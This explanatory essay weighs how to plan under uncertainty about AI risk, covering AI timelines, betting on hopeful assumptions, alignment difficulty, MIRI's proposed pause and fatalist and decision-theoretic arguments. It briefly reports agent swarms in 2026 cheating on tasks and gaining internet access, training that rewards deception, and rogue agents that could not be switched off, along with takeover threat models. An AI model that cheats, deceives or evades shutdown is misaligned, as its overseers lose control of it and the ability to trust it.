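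Ord's own median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. He defines it roughly as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. He gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between about 3 and 100 years from now. Such a wide range doesn't justify picking whichever date is convenient. He wants governments to prepare for an early arrival even though he considers a later one more likely.

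Wide uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive makes slow projects more attractive than many people think. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that transformative AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says that even a 50% loss is acceptable if the project would otherwise have had 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. The decision to start such a project can still be right if AI arrives the year before it is finished, though the people involved may feel foolish.

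The 80% figure holds only if the same amount of work does as much good in early worlds as in late ones. If work that pays off in the next five years does three times as much good in the early worlds, those worlds have a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.8 for the rest. The book then keeps 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of its value compared with such work. A project that would otherwise be ten times as good as that work is still much better, but one that would be only one and a half times as good is now worse.

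Ord's examples of slow projects include Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 and which now has more than 10,000 members pledged to give. Such cases show that large multipliers are possible, but like Coxon's resignation, they are the ones people remember. The average result of similar attempts, including those that failed, is a better guide for someone starting an organisation.

The main objection in the comments on Ord's essay came from a commenter who accepted his wide range of dates but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter argued that people have more leverage if timelines are short, that AI is fairly likely to automate AI research within five years, and that work for short timelines usually remains useful in longer ones. Another commenter doubted the last point, because AI companies have used the belief that powerful AI is coming soon to justify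 building it themselves. If it isn't coming soon, that work has made the situation worse.

Ord thinks people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly against AI arriving early. A third commenter disagreed, arguing that much research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be time to put the results into practice, and that hardly any of it explains what would solve those problems if there isn't. The commenter wanted more effort to go into slowing AI down. A calculation that treats the probabilities of the arrival dates as fixed would leave out the value of a campaign that delayed AI from 2028 to 2035.

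A community can reconcile these views more easily than one person can. Ord suggests that people specialise. Those who can achieve something now would continue, while those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior post over ten years would take it. A policy adviser and a first-year student could then reasonably plan for different dates even if they agree on how likely each date is. The community needs to track how many people are preparing for each period, since otherwise everyone might specialise in the same years.

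### Research for AI systems to finish

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that work on a theory that needs thirty more years could still help even if powerful AI arrives in three, because people could direct AI systems to continue it. A partly developed theory would give the systems something definite to work from. Without it, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study. The post applies this argument especially to decision theory and the theory of agents, which are unlikely to have practical uses soon.

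The argument has become more plausible now that AI systems do a growing share of research at the leading companies. But somebody still has to choose to devote computing power to the theory. One commenter thought an agenda would probably never get that computing power if the companies' leaders didn't respect it. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models instead. This reply is weaker in 2026 than when the post appeared, since developers often keep their strongest models to themselves for months. The AI must also be trustworthy enough to continue alignment research honestly, and making AI trustworthy is the problem the research was meant to solve.

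Other commenters pointed out that work on a distant theory takes time away from the systems that exist now, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will keep its value. One guessed that short timelines reduce that value by a factor of about ten. Suppose an agenda is worth 100 units if people have time to finish it and 10 if they have to hand it to AI systems. With a 30% chance of short timelines, its expected value is 73 units, including 3 from the handover. With a 90% chance, it is 19, including 9 from the handover. The possibility of a handover thus almost doubles the agenda's expected value for someone who is nearly sure that AI will arrive soon, but that value is still about three-quarters lower than it is with a 30% chance.

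## When acting on a hopeful assumption becomes wishful thinking

Suppose a researcher has a plan for aligning superintelligence that her colleagues think will almost certainly fail. She replies that if it can't work, everyone is doomed anyway, so she may as well assume that it can. The cancellation argument doesn't justify this assumption, although her reply resembles it. It only justifies ignoring worlds where none of her options makes a difference, and her colleagues haven't said that her other options would be useless if this plan can't work.

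Yudkowsky attacked this kind of reply in his post of 1 April 2022, which recommended "death with dignity". He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so he was advising people to keep improving the odds, not to give up or pretend that the odds were good.

### What surviving worlds look like

Yudkowsky's main objection is that worlds where people survive probably don't look like the one the researcher is imagining. He thinks people survive because they keep working on the problem as it really is until something turns out easier than they expected, and they have the resources and good sense to use the opportunity. The lucky surprise is much less likely to be the particular one somebody's plan depends on.

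Suppose the researcher's understanding of AI implies a 0.1% chance of success. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that she is badly wrong in a way that makes the problem easier, in which case the chance of success is 20%. Her overall estimate is about 1.1%, and more than 90% of that comes from the possibility that she is wrong. So she has reason to prepare for worlds more hopeful than the one she expects. But if her plan helps with only one in twenty of the ways she could be wrong, it is useless in most of the worlds where people survive.

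Preparation that helps with many different surprises is usually better. In a discussion published in late 2021, Yudkowsky said he wanted a group of trustworthy people who could run large machine-learning projects without publishing them. He thought people would plausibly need such a group to take advantage of any lucky break. He wasn't sure how to set one up, and he called his few ideas for it to try stupid.

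He also warned against expecting surprises to be mostly pleasant. When people misunderstand rocketry, their rocket usually blows up earlier than they had feared, rather than landing where they wanted on half the fuel.

One reader compared the researcher to someone who decides when young to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. As the evidence against time travel accumulates, he can keep planning as if time travel were possible, or he can invent a flying car. The flying car is less ambitious, but he can work on it without assuming anything he thinks is false.

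### Stacked assumptions

People who adopt one convenient assumption tend to adopt more, and the chance that all of them are true falls quickly. Suppose the researcher's plan would raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points if it worked. It works only if the leading company adopts her method, which she thinks is 30% likely. She later discovers that the method must also keep working on much more capable systems, then that rival companies must copy it, and so on. Each new assumption also has a 30% chance of being true, independent of the others.

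| Assumptions the plan needs | Chance that all are true | Expected gain in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3 points |
| 2 | 9% | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.27 points |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.08 points |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.02 points |

A more modest project would raise the chance of survival by only 1 percentage point, but it depends on a single assumption with a 30% chance of being true. Its expected gain is 0.3 percentage points, about twelve times that of the ambitious plan, which depends on five assumptions.

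The researcher is right to prefer the ambitious plan at first, but she should switch when she discovers the third assumption. She won't if she responds to each discovery by saying that everyone is doomed anyway if the new assumption is false, because she will keep crediting her plan with the full 10 points. Yudkowsky observes that people who reason like this usually don't count how often they have done it.

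The number of assumptions matters less than the chance that all of them are true. If the first has a 30% chance of being true, and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones are true, there is a 12% chance that all of them are true. The plan is then worth 1.2 points, four times as much as the modest project. The two would be worth the same if that chance were 3%.

### "Exactly one"

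Yudkowsky wrote that if expected value ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person would get to make "exactly one" of them, ever. That limit isn't a strict rule, because three independent assumptions with a 50% chance each are all true 12.5% of the time, which is much better than one assumption with a 1% chance. The count also depends on wording, since "the United States and China sign a treaty and obey it" could be one assumption or four. And if survival requires two different things, a person comparing plans with equal downsides can ignore worlds that lack either one, because those worlds are lost whatever anyone does.

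The limit of one hopeful assumption makes more sense as a rule of thumb. Someone who has risked everything on one assumption has nothing left to risk on a second, and a person who allows herself only one has to notice when she is about to make another. A commenter on Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, recalled Yudkowsky saying that people could make such an assumption "approximately once" without it being a bad idea, and "approximately" suits a rule of thumb.

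### First estimates are too hopeful

The 30% figures may be too high. Yudkowsky thinks alignment resembles rocketry and computer security, where things that seem workable on paper usually fail. He wrote that even a plan he thought should definitely work might have only a 50% chance in practice, and that a plan that seems to have a 40% chance has none.

Part of the reason is that people choose the most promising of many ideas. Suppose the researcher thinks of 100 plans, of which two would work. She has an 80% chance of being impressed by a plan that would work and a 10% chance of being impressed by one that wouldn't. On average, about 11 plans will impress her and fewer than two of those would work, so a plan that impresses her has only a 14% chance of working.

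These numbers support discounting the 40% heavily, but not to zero. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's rule would make nearly all plans equally worthless, so nobody could use it to choose between them. He was probably exaggerating to make a point about overconfidence.

The discount reduces the value of plans with many assumptions the most. If each of the researcher's 30% estimates should have been 20%, the modest project loses a third of its value, while the plan that needs five assumptions loses almost nine-tenths.

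### How desperate plans do harm

People who believe "we are doomed anyway" can also overlook that a plan might make things worse, because they treat a small chance of survival as zero. Suppose other people's efforts have a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A reckless plan might succeed where they would fail, which adds 0.5 percentage points, but it also discredits them and lowers their chance to 4%. The overall chance of survival falls from 5% to 4.5%.

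Yudkowsky thinks such schemes are usually harmful because the people who invent them dismiss objections instead of answering them. Even a harmless scheme uses money and talent that could have gone to more realistic work.

He applied the same reasoning to lying, such as exaggerating how much hope there is so that supporters stay calm and keep giving. If well-meaning people are willing to lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate when a real opportunity appears. He also advised against running through the streets screaming about doom, because it leads others to associate the belief with people who can't control themselves.

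Another of his examples is robbing a bank for a good cause. He thinks a competent consequentialist can see without being told that bank robbers get caught, ruin reputations and weaken trust, and that anyone who can't see this should rely on ordinary moral judgement instead. He also thinks a hopeless situation doesn't make it more acceptable to break one's principles, because there is little reason to break them for a scheme that almost certainly won't save anyone.

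Commenters on Ladish's post worried about what readers might do with such ideas. One pointed out that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem. If talk of desperate odds inspires 99 people to useful work that adds 0.001 points each, and one person to something that subtracts 0.2 points, the total effect is harmful. Ladish accepted the concern but thought that people drawn to rash plans are usually bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. That example is only partly reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people. Another commenter advised readers to avoid anything questionable or too clever, persuade their friends and volunteer for an existing project.

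### Playing to your outs

Ladish agreed with most of Yudkowsky's strategy but found "dying with dignity" depressing. The phrase reminded him of terminally ill patients who have accepted death. He preferred the idea of an *out*, which Eli Rose had suggested to him and which comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An out is something that could still happen that would let a losing player win, such as drawing a particular card.

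A card player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two cards among the forty left in her deck. She should play so that either card wins the game, even if this means losing by more when she draws neither, because a narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one. She can do this while knowing that her chance of winning is only 5%.

Ladish admitted that he knew of no outs for AI, and thought people might have to spend most of their time looking for some. They could search for new approaches to alignment, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would buy time. He was not suggesting that they pick an unlikely scheme and assume it will work.

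He distinguished *comfortable improbabilities* from things that have to work for people to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. Suppose survival requires a way to detect when an AI system is lying about its goals. A researcher can work on that even if she doubts that companies would use her method. But if she assumes that AI systems will never lie, because otherwise her current project is useless, she has chosen a comfortable improbability.

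The cancellation argument depends on this distinction. Every plan fails in worlds that lack something necessary for success, so those worlds don't affect the comparison between plans. But other plans may still succeed if a comfortable improbability is false, so the researcher has to include those worlds. She may also be mistaken about what is necessary.

Several commenters thought the card game was misleading. A *Magic* player can look through her own deck and count her outs, but nobody knows all the outs in life. Something that looks like an out may not be one, and people who concentrate on the outs they have thought of may ruin others without noticing. Suppose the researcher knows of one out with a 2% chance of arising, and others she hasn't thought of have a combined chance of 6%. If one arises, she currently has a 40% chance of using it successfully. Preparing only for the known out raises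 that chance to 80% for it but lowers it to 20% for the others. Her overall chance of success falls by 0.4 percentage points, because she gains 0.8 points from the known out and loses 1.2 from the others.

One of the outs may be that the situation is less dire than it looks. A commenter argued that a player in that position nearly always does better with ordinary good play than with a desperate gamble. And if a hundred people each play to a different out without shared leadership, they may get in one another's way.

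Ladish took these points seriously but thought the greater danger was that people would stop looking for good plans. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. That is one anecdote, and Ladish said he didn't know how large the effect was. He was confident only that his own phrase worked better for him and for people like him.

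### Log odds as a goal

Yudkowsky expected people to lose heart if doubling the chance of survival only took it "from 0% to 0%". Measuring progress in log odds lets them see the improvement. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and each doubling of the odds adds one *bit* to their base-2 logarithm.

Going from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, which slightly more than doubles them. Going from 50% to 67% changes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. The two improvements are therefore almost equal in log odds, but the first adds 1 percentage point and the second adds 17. With eight billion lives at stake, the first saves 80 million lives in expectation and the second saves about 1.3 billion.

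Raising the log odds of survival is a poor goal for anyone who cares about the probability of survival. Suppose one project would raise the chance of success from 1% to 4% in very hard worlds, and another would raise it from 50% to 60% in moderately hard ones. The first project increases the log odds more than three times as much, but if the two kinds of world are equally probable, the second reduces the probability of catastrophe more than three times as much.

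The measure can also mislead someone who starts from a single estimate. If the chance of success is 1%, a cautious plan might be certain to raise it to 2%, while a gamble might be equally likely to raise it to 4% or lower it to 0.5%. The gamble gives a better average chance, 2.25%, but its average log odds are half a bit lower than the cautious plan's. Someone maximising average log odds would choose the cautious plan and accept a slightly higher chance of extinction.

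Log odds are still useful for comparing plans that have predictable effects and the same starting point, because the plan that raises the probability of survival most also raises the log odds most. A commenter on Ladish's post suggested that people are better at judging which of two plans is more dignified than at judging which makes death less likely. If the chance of survival feels like zero under both plans, people may be able to judge only which is more dignified.

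Log odds also help when many contributions have to build on one another. If humanity starts with a 0.1% chance and ten projects each double the odds, the chance rises to about 51%. The first project seems to add 0.1 points and the last seems to add 17, but if any one of the ten were missing, the chance would be only 34%. So if all ten happen, they are equally important. If the researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that the other nine will happen, her project is worth at least 0.17 points, which is more than it appears to add today. She could reach the same answer with ordinary probabilities if she included other people's future work, but log odds make that work harder to forget.

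A substitute goal also probably does less damage than a false belief. The researcher who persuades herself that her plan will work may start to make bad predictions about AI in general, because her other beliefs depend on that one. If she aims to raise the log odds of success instead, she can keep her estimate of 1% and needs to convert her results into percentage points only when she decides what her work is worth.

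### Whether to assume that alignment is easy

A common hopeful assumption is that alignment is easy. Tamsin Leake's *Continue working on hard alignment! Don't give up!* (2023) responds to people who had started to act as if this were true because otherwise everyone was doomed. Leake uses "hard" alignment to mean the problem MIRI had long worked on, in which powerful AI systems by default pursue goals of no value to people and destroy everything else in the process. Alignment is "easy" if part of that picture is wrong.

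Leake weighs each case by its probability and by how much people can achieve in it. Suppose a year of work raises the chance of success by 0.02 points if alignment is hard and by 0.04 if it is easy. Working on the hard case is then better if its probability is above two-thirds. Leake thought the probability was high enough, and had a plan for the hard case that seemed workable.

In a later exchange, Leake added that people can't choose to save only the "timelines" where alignment is easy, because its difficulty is a logical fact. If alignment is hard, it is hard in every possible future, just as a theorem is provable in all of them or none. The researcher doesn't know how hard it is, so she can still weigh a plan by how likely she thinks it is that alignment is easy. But if she bets on its being easy and is wrong, she can't assume that her work will help in some other future.

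Several commenters replied that the view that alignment is hard looked false. One cited a then-new technique for training a model on human preferences from the start instead of adding them at the end. Another thought this promising but said there was no direct evidence of what would happen when further training turned such a model into an agent. The first commenter also blamed pessimism on people's appetite for bad news, and the second replied that optimism bias is well documented too, but neither bias is evidence of how hard alignment is.

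These critics thought the evidence favoured easy alignment, and would have had the same reason to think so if nobody's life had depended on it. They may have been wrong, but they weren't engaged in wishful thinking. The people Leake was addressing had no such evidence and appealed only to how bad the alternative would be. Another commenter complained that Leake's post used "playing their outs" to mean acting as if alignment were easy, and said they had warned Ladish about this exact misuse a year earlier.

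### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky offered a more general case for hope in 2023, which he called "success without dignity". He thought people had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He argued that AI systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Companies could, for example, train other AI systems to argue that a model was dangerous, or search hard for inputs that made it misbehave. If aligned systems then greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, they could do safety research, help monitor other developers, or convince governments to act by demonstrating the danger.

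Karnofsky considered three objections: AI might quickly become much more capable than its supervisors, it might develop ambitious goals of its own even at human level, or a few misaligned systems might be able to do decisive damage despite being outnumbered. He gave each less than a 50% chance of being right, but together they could still make success unlikely. If each has a 40% chance, they are independent, and any one would be fatal, the chance of escaping all three is about 22%. That is consistent with his modest claim but wouldn't support a much more confident one.

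He compared society's likely response to a bed net full of holes, which may still keep the person under it from catching malaria. He thought most successful human projects look disastrous from close up, and suggested the eradication of smallpox as an example. Many kinds of work can therefore help, including communicating well and building a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that some people preferred to believe only a brilliant insight could save the world because they disliked that sort of work, in which case pessimism can be as convenient as optimism.

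These views were about the AI of 2022 and early 2023. Karnofsky's hope rested partly on companies then training their best models mostly to predict text, with little of the trial-and-error training that can reward deception. He expected this situation to get worse. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, swarms of agents coordinated in 2026 to cheat on their tasks and get access to the internet. This behavior weakens the hope that such systems will be safe without much effort.

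Other evidence since then has been more encouraging. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts the threat of a model trained only to predict text becoming an agent with its own goals at 1–5%. The earlier estimate was 5–10%, and it fell because models have remained predictors through a great deal of scaling. Other difficulties remain, and the main one of this type in practice has been models that adopt misaligned personas.

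Experts still disagree about how hard alignment is. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post available by April 2026, attributes much of the variation in their estimates of AI risk to this disagreement. If alignment is about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, governments and companies could afford to solve it. If it is close to impossible, the only rational course is enforcing a pause before anyone builds superintelligence.

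### What MIRI now proposes

MIRI has chosen the pause. In 2020 its leaders became pessimistic about alignment research succeeding in time and, according to MIRI's own history, turned to "chasing what scraps of hope remained". Not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. When a colleague surveyed the staff about a year before the 2022 post, five researchers answered, and they put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

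In 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to the warnings, and that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The success of ChatGPT then started a far wider discussion of extinction, and in 2023 MIRI moved much of its effort to informing the public and politicians. Yudkowsky and colleagues recall that by January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman was holding up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the chamber. This public attention was the kind of lucky break Yudkowsky had told people to be ready for, though it has not yet produced a halt.

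MIRI still says that alignment is not on track, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves it. Its home page calls for countries to coordinate and enforce a moratorium on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI that would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. A recent MIRI memo argues that AI agents will probably soon be self-sufficient, so nobody could stop a rogue one by simply switching it off.

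A halt depends on several assumptions too. Governments have to want one, agree on its terms, catch anyone who breaks it, and maintain it until alignment research succeeds. If each had an independent 30% chance, the chance of all four would be under 1%. They are probably not independent, though, since governments frightened enough to sign a treaty would also be more willing to pay for inspectors.

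Whether a halt is a comfortable improbability depends on how hard alignment is. If MIRI is right that nobody can align superintelligence in time without a halt, then people survive only in worlds that have one, and campaigning for a halt is work on something survival requires. If Karnofsky is right, people also survive in some worlds without a halt, and a donor who ignored those worlds would undervalue safety work inside the companies.

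### A test for self-deception

The researcher can usefully ask herself how improbable her assumptions would have to become before she changed her plan. In the earlier example, she should move to the modest project once the chance that all her assumptions are true falls below 3%. With the figures from Leake's comparison, someone working on hard alignment should switch when its probability falls below two-thirds. If the researcher can't name a threshold, and says she would be doomed anyway if her assumptions were false, she is probably deceiving herself.

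The one legitimate exception is a choice between two projects that need the same resources and depend on the same assumption. The assumption's probability shouldn't affect that choice. But the person choosing first has to check that all her other options, including dull ones such as supporting someone else's project, would also be useless if the assumption were false. She also has to check that neither project would do harm in that case.

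She should write the figure down early and update it with each new assumption. The assumptions tend to come years apart, and by the third she may have given up a career for the plan. A colleague with no stake in the plan could keep the list of assumptions for her.

A plan can pass this test and still be a long shot. If the researcher thinks there is a 4% chance that all her assumptions are true, her plan is worth 0.4 points, which is better than the modest project. She can tell a funder that it has a 96% chance of failing and still ask for the money. If she can keep working only by telling the funder, or herself, that it will probably succeed, she should go back to the list.

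## Whether deliberating makes sense if the outcome is already settled

A researcher who has weighed her plans carefully may still suspect that deliberating is pointless. Perhaps the laws of physics and the present state of the world already settle whether people survive the development of AI. She may then conclude that she needn't bother, whichever outcome is settled.

### The lazy argument

Ancient philosophers called this the *lazy* or *idle* argument. Cicero's *De Fato* (translated by H. Rackham, 1942), written in 44 BC, applies it to someone who is ill:

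1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you won't recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works equally well without the word "fate", as long as the sentence "You will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because someone who doesn't believe in fate may still think there is a fact about whether people will survive AI.

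Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument that it makes deliberating pointless. He thought some events are fated whatever anyone does, such as Socrates dying on a certain day, while others are fated together with the acts that bring them about. For example, Laius cannot be fated to have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Similarly, a patient may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover as a result. In that case, the argument's first premise, that a patient who is fated to recover will do so whether or not he calls a doctor, is false.

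This doesn't settle whether calling the doctor is up to the patient. Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, thought the lazy argument was carelessly constructed and offered a different one. He argued that if earlier causes produce everything, then nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus would have rejected the first step because, according to Aulus Gellius in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), he held that fate is an unalterable chain of events but that people still control their plans and decisions.

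Philosophers still disagree about this, but the researcher doesn't have to resolve the disagreement before she deliberates. A chess program's code and the position on the board may determine its next move, yet the program plays far better if it compares many moves than if it plays the first legal one. The comparison is one of the causes of the move. If the researcher stops thinking about her options because her choice is already settled, she will probably make a worse choice.

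### The air raid

The philosopher Michael Dummett, in *Bringing About the Past* (1964), recalls that a version of the lazy argument was very popular in London during the wartime bombing. According to this argument, when the siren sounds, either you are going to be killed or you aren't. If you are, any precautions will fail, and if you aren't, they are unnecessary. People applied the same reasoning to single bombs, saying that a bomb either had your number on it or didn't.

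Dummett traces the mistake to the word "if". In a weak sense of the word, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if it is true that you won't be killed, it follows in this sense that you won't be killed if you stay out of the shelter. But if you do go to the shelter, "If I stay out, I won't be killed" and "If I stay out, I will be killed" are both true, because you don't stay out. Since both can be true, the first doesn't show that the shelter is useless. There may be a stronger sense of "if" in which the two sentences conflict, but in that sense "You won't be killed" doesn't imply that you would have survived outside. Dummett prefers not to rely on the stronger sense because it is notoriously hard to explain.

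Suppose a thousand people go to shelters during an air raid that would have killed 20 of them in the open, and 5 of those 20 die anyway. Sheltering was useless for those 5 and unnecessary for the 980 who would have survived outside, but it saved the other 15. The fatalist sorts people only by whether they are going to be killed, so he counts those 15 among the people who needed no precautions.

The three groups match the doomed, safe-by-default and contingent worlds. Someone who sorts worlds only by outcome has no category for contingent worlds, and will conclude that action is pointless no matter how many contingent worlds there are.

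### Determined, independent and unknown outcomes

An outcome is *determined* if the present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one result. It is *independent* of a person's action if the result would be the same whatever she did. It is *unknown* to her if she can't tell what the result will be. "It is already settled" can mean that the outcome is determined or that it is independent, but only independence means that her action makes no difference to the result.

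The date of the next eclipse doesn't depend on anything the researcher does. Neither does a digit of pi, even if nobody has calculated it yet. The result of the chess program's next game may be determined, but it depends on how well the program searches. The researcher can even know an outcome that depends on her. For example, she can be nearly certain that she will be at work tomorrow, because she has decided to go.

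Some facts about AI don't depend on her either. As Leake pointed out, alignment is equally difficult in every possible future. But whether people solve the problem in time depends on what they do, even if physics already determines what they will do.

Not knowing the outcome is no reason to act by itself, as Thornley's example of God's coin toss showed.

### Soares and his critics on overdetermined survival

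The difference between these ideas emerged when Nate Soares and David Matolcsi argued about Matolcsi's proposal that civilisations which survive AI could give up resources to save those that otherwise wouldn't. Survivors can do this only if they are common enough, so the two discussed how common survivors are. Both assumed that quantum events continually split the world into branches with different histories.

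The share of branches in which something happens can be very different from anyone's degree of belief that it will happen. A program with a bug gives the same wrong answer in nearly every branch, even though the particles in the computer behave differently from branch to branch. A programmer who hasn't run the program yet may put the chance of a right answer at 50%, while knowing that the program will be right in nearly all branches or in almost none.

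Soares thinks survival is probably *overdetermined* in this way, meaning that small random events wouldn't change it. He guessed that if a group of people comes nowhere near solving alignment, the branches in which those same people survive make up less than 2^−75 of the total, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². That is roughly the point at which survivors could no longer buy the others a single star, and he didn't get it by estimating anyone's chances. He also thought the share would be much larger if the branches were counted from decades earlier, because random events would then have changed who was born.

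Matolcsi replied that if the outcome is so overdetermined, Soares should give up AI safety and pay for malaria nets instead. Random events affect how much work Soares does, since he might fall ill or lose his career in a scandal. Matolcsi estimated that a year from now, a lucky branch would contain about a hundredth of a year more work like Soares's than a typical branch. If the chance of success differs by less than 2^−72 between those branches, a whole year of such work raises that chance by at most about 2 in 10²⁰, which amounts to less than a billionth of a life in expectation with eight billion lives at stake.

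Another commenter supposed that Soares, through his work, lowers the risk of a takeover by 1 in 10 billion. A single chance event could have prevented his birth, so one such event can change the risk by that much, which is more than a trillion times 2^−75. Even a few lucky events that gave him one more week of work in a twenty-year career would change it by about 1 in 10 trillion.

Soares answered that the outcome is probably overdetermined one way or the other, but we don't know which. We don't know, for instance, how open the public is to argument, or how sensibly governments would respond if public opinion changed. He asked whether Matolcsi would give up on a deterministic universe "on the mere grounds that the answer is deterministic".

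That is a good reply to the lazy argument, and much the same as Chrysippus's. If an engineer reliably adds the missing bolts to a bridge, the bridge stands in nearly every branch because she added them.

Matolcsi's objection, however, was about the size of the effect. If the bridge would fall without the engineer, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she falls ill and nobody replaces her, then it falls in at least 1 branch in 1,000. An outcome that depends on one fallible person can't be certain to within 2^−75. So people who think a year of their own work matters must believe there are worlds where the outcome is much less overdetermined than that. It doesn't help to be unsure whether the world is overdetermined to be lost or to be saved, just as it doesn't help to be unsure how God's coin will land.

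Soares largely accepted this. His figure was only for worlds that are already doomed, and he agreed that his choices get their meaning from the worlds whose chances of survival are "sensitive to my choices". Those are the contingent worlds. By the cancellation argument, the overdetermined worlds do not affect the comparison between choices, whichever way they are settled.

### A thousand people who reason alike

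Matolcsi anticipated that Soares could also defend himself by saying that his own effect is tiny, but that similar people in worlds where the outcome is still open are making the same decision for the same reasons. Matolcsi thought Soares could not use this defence because he had rejected a similar claim about the bargain. Matolcsi had argued that if people here decide to pay, their luckier counterparts probably decide the same, so the decision here helps save the doomed. Soares had compared this to a small child taking credit for a fireman's rescue.

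The issue also arises if there is only one world. Imagine 1,000 people with similar training and values, each considering leaving their job to work on AI risk. Each one who does adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, so all of them together would add 1 point. How much of an increase should one of them attribute to her own decision?

Under causal decision theory, her move is worth 0.001 points, unless her example persuades others. Under evidential decision theory, it is worth more if it is a sign that others will move. Suppose she thinks each of the others has a 40% chance of moving, and learning that she herself moves would raise that to 60%. She should then expect about 200 more of them to move, for a gain of about 0.2 points.

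Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory*, which treats a choice as the output of a way of reasoning. The person choosing considers what would happen if that way of reasoning produced a different output wherever anyone used it. If 300 of the 1,000, including her, reason in the same way, she should count 0.3 points. She shouldn't count people who merely tend to move when she does, for instance because they saw the same advertisement.

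| Theory | What counts | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What her own move brings about | 0.001 points |
| Evidential | What her move leads her to expect | about 0.2 points |
| Functional | What her way of reasoning leads everyone who uses it to do | 0.3 points |

The larger figures are easy to misuse because the other people have to make sacrifices too. If the good outcome saves eight billion lives, one person's move saves 80,000 lives in expectation and sacrifices one career. All 1,000 moves together save 80 million lives in expectation and sacrifice 1,000 careers, which is still 80,000 lives per career. So if she cares about everyone's sacrifices equally, the correlation makes the decision look bigger but doesn't change the answer. If she compares the full 1 point with her own career alone, she overstates the case by a factor of 1,000.

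Correlation between choices can change the answer when contributions work only in combination. In the example of the ten laboratories, pausing is worth 6*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance that the other nine all pause, and carrying on is worth 0. Causal decision theory uses the laboratory's overall estimate of *p*. If that is 10%, pausing is worth −0.4, so the theory recommends carrying on. Evidential decision theory uses the chance that the others all pause given that this laboratory does. If that is 50%, pausing is worth 2, so the theory recommends pausing.

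### Whether a correlation is an effect

One objection is that if the researcher stays in her job, the other 999 will do what they would have done anyway. Her move may be a sign that they will move too, but it doesn't cause them to.

Dummett's paper gives an example that helps to test this. The young men of a tribe travel for two days to hunt lions, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, even after the hunt is over. Critics tell him that it is pointless to go on dancing then, because the men have already been either brave or cowardly. Dummett observes that this is the fatalist's argument in the past tense, and that the chief can give the same reply. The chief may have good evidence that the men turn out to have been brave when he dances for six days and cowardly when he stops after four.

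The critics pose a stronger challenge when they ask the chief to dance after observers have reported that the men were cowards. If he dances and the report is true, his belief that the dancing works becomes weaker. If he inexplicably can't dance, the men's bravery seems to make his dancing possible, and he is only finding out how they behaved. He can avoid both results if the observers often turn out to have lied. Dummett concludes that the chief can't keep all three of these beliefs: that his dancing makes earlier bravery more likely, that he can dance whenever he chooses, and that he can find out how the men behaved independently of whether he intends to dance. Most people would give up one of the first two, but Dummett knows of no argument that would force the chief to do so if he preferred to give up the third.

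The researcher can try a similar test. Suppose the other 999 have already decided and, before she decides, someone shows her a list of who moved. She can then learn nothing new about their choices from her own, so the evidential gain shrinks from 0.2 points to the 0.001 points she adds herself. A causal decision theorist will say that the rest was never her doing. An evidential decision theorist can answer that she usually has no such list and has to choose with the evidence she has. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether the expected good news is a reason to act, and no further information about the 999 would settle that.

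### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who can't decide between the theories might act on the one under which her choice matters most. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues defend a careful version of this idea.

In this thought experiment, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains either ten doses or none. You may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put ten doses in B if she expected you to take only B, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because B's contents are already fixed and A adds a dose. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only B, because people who do so nearly always find ten doses.

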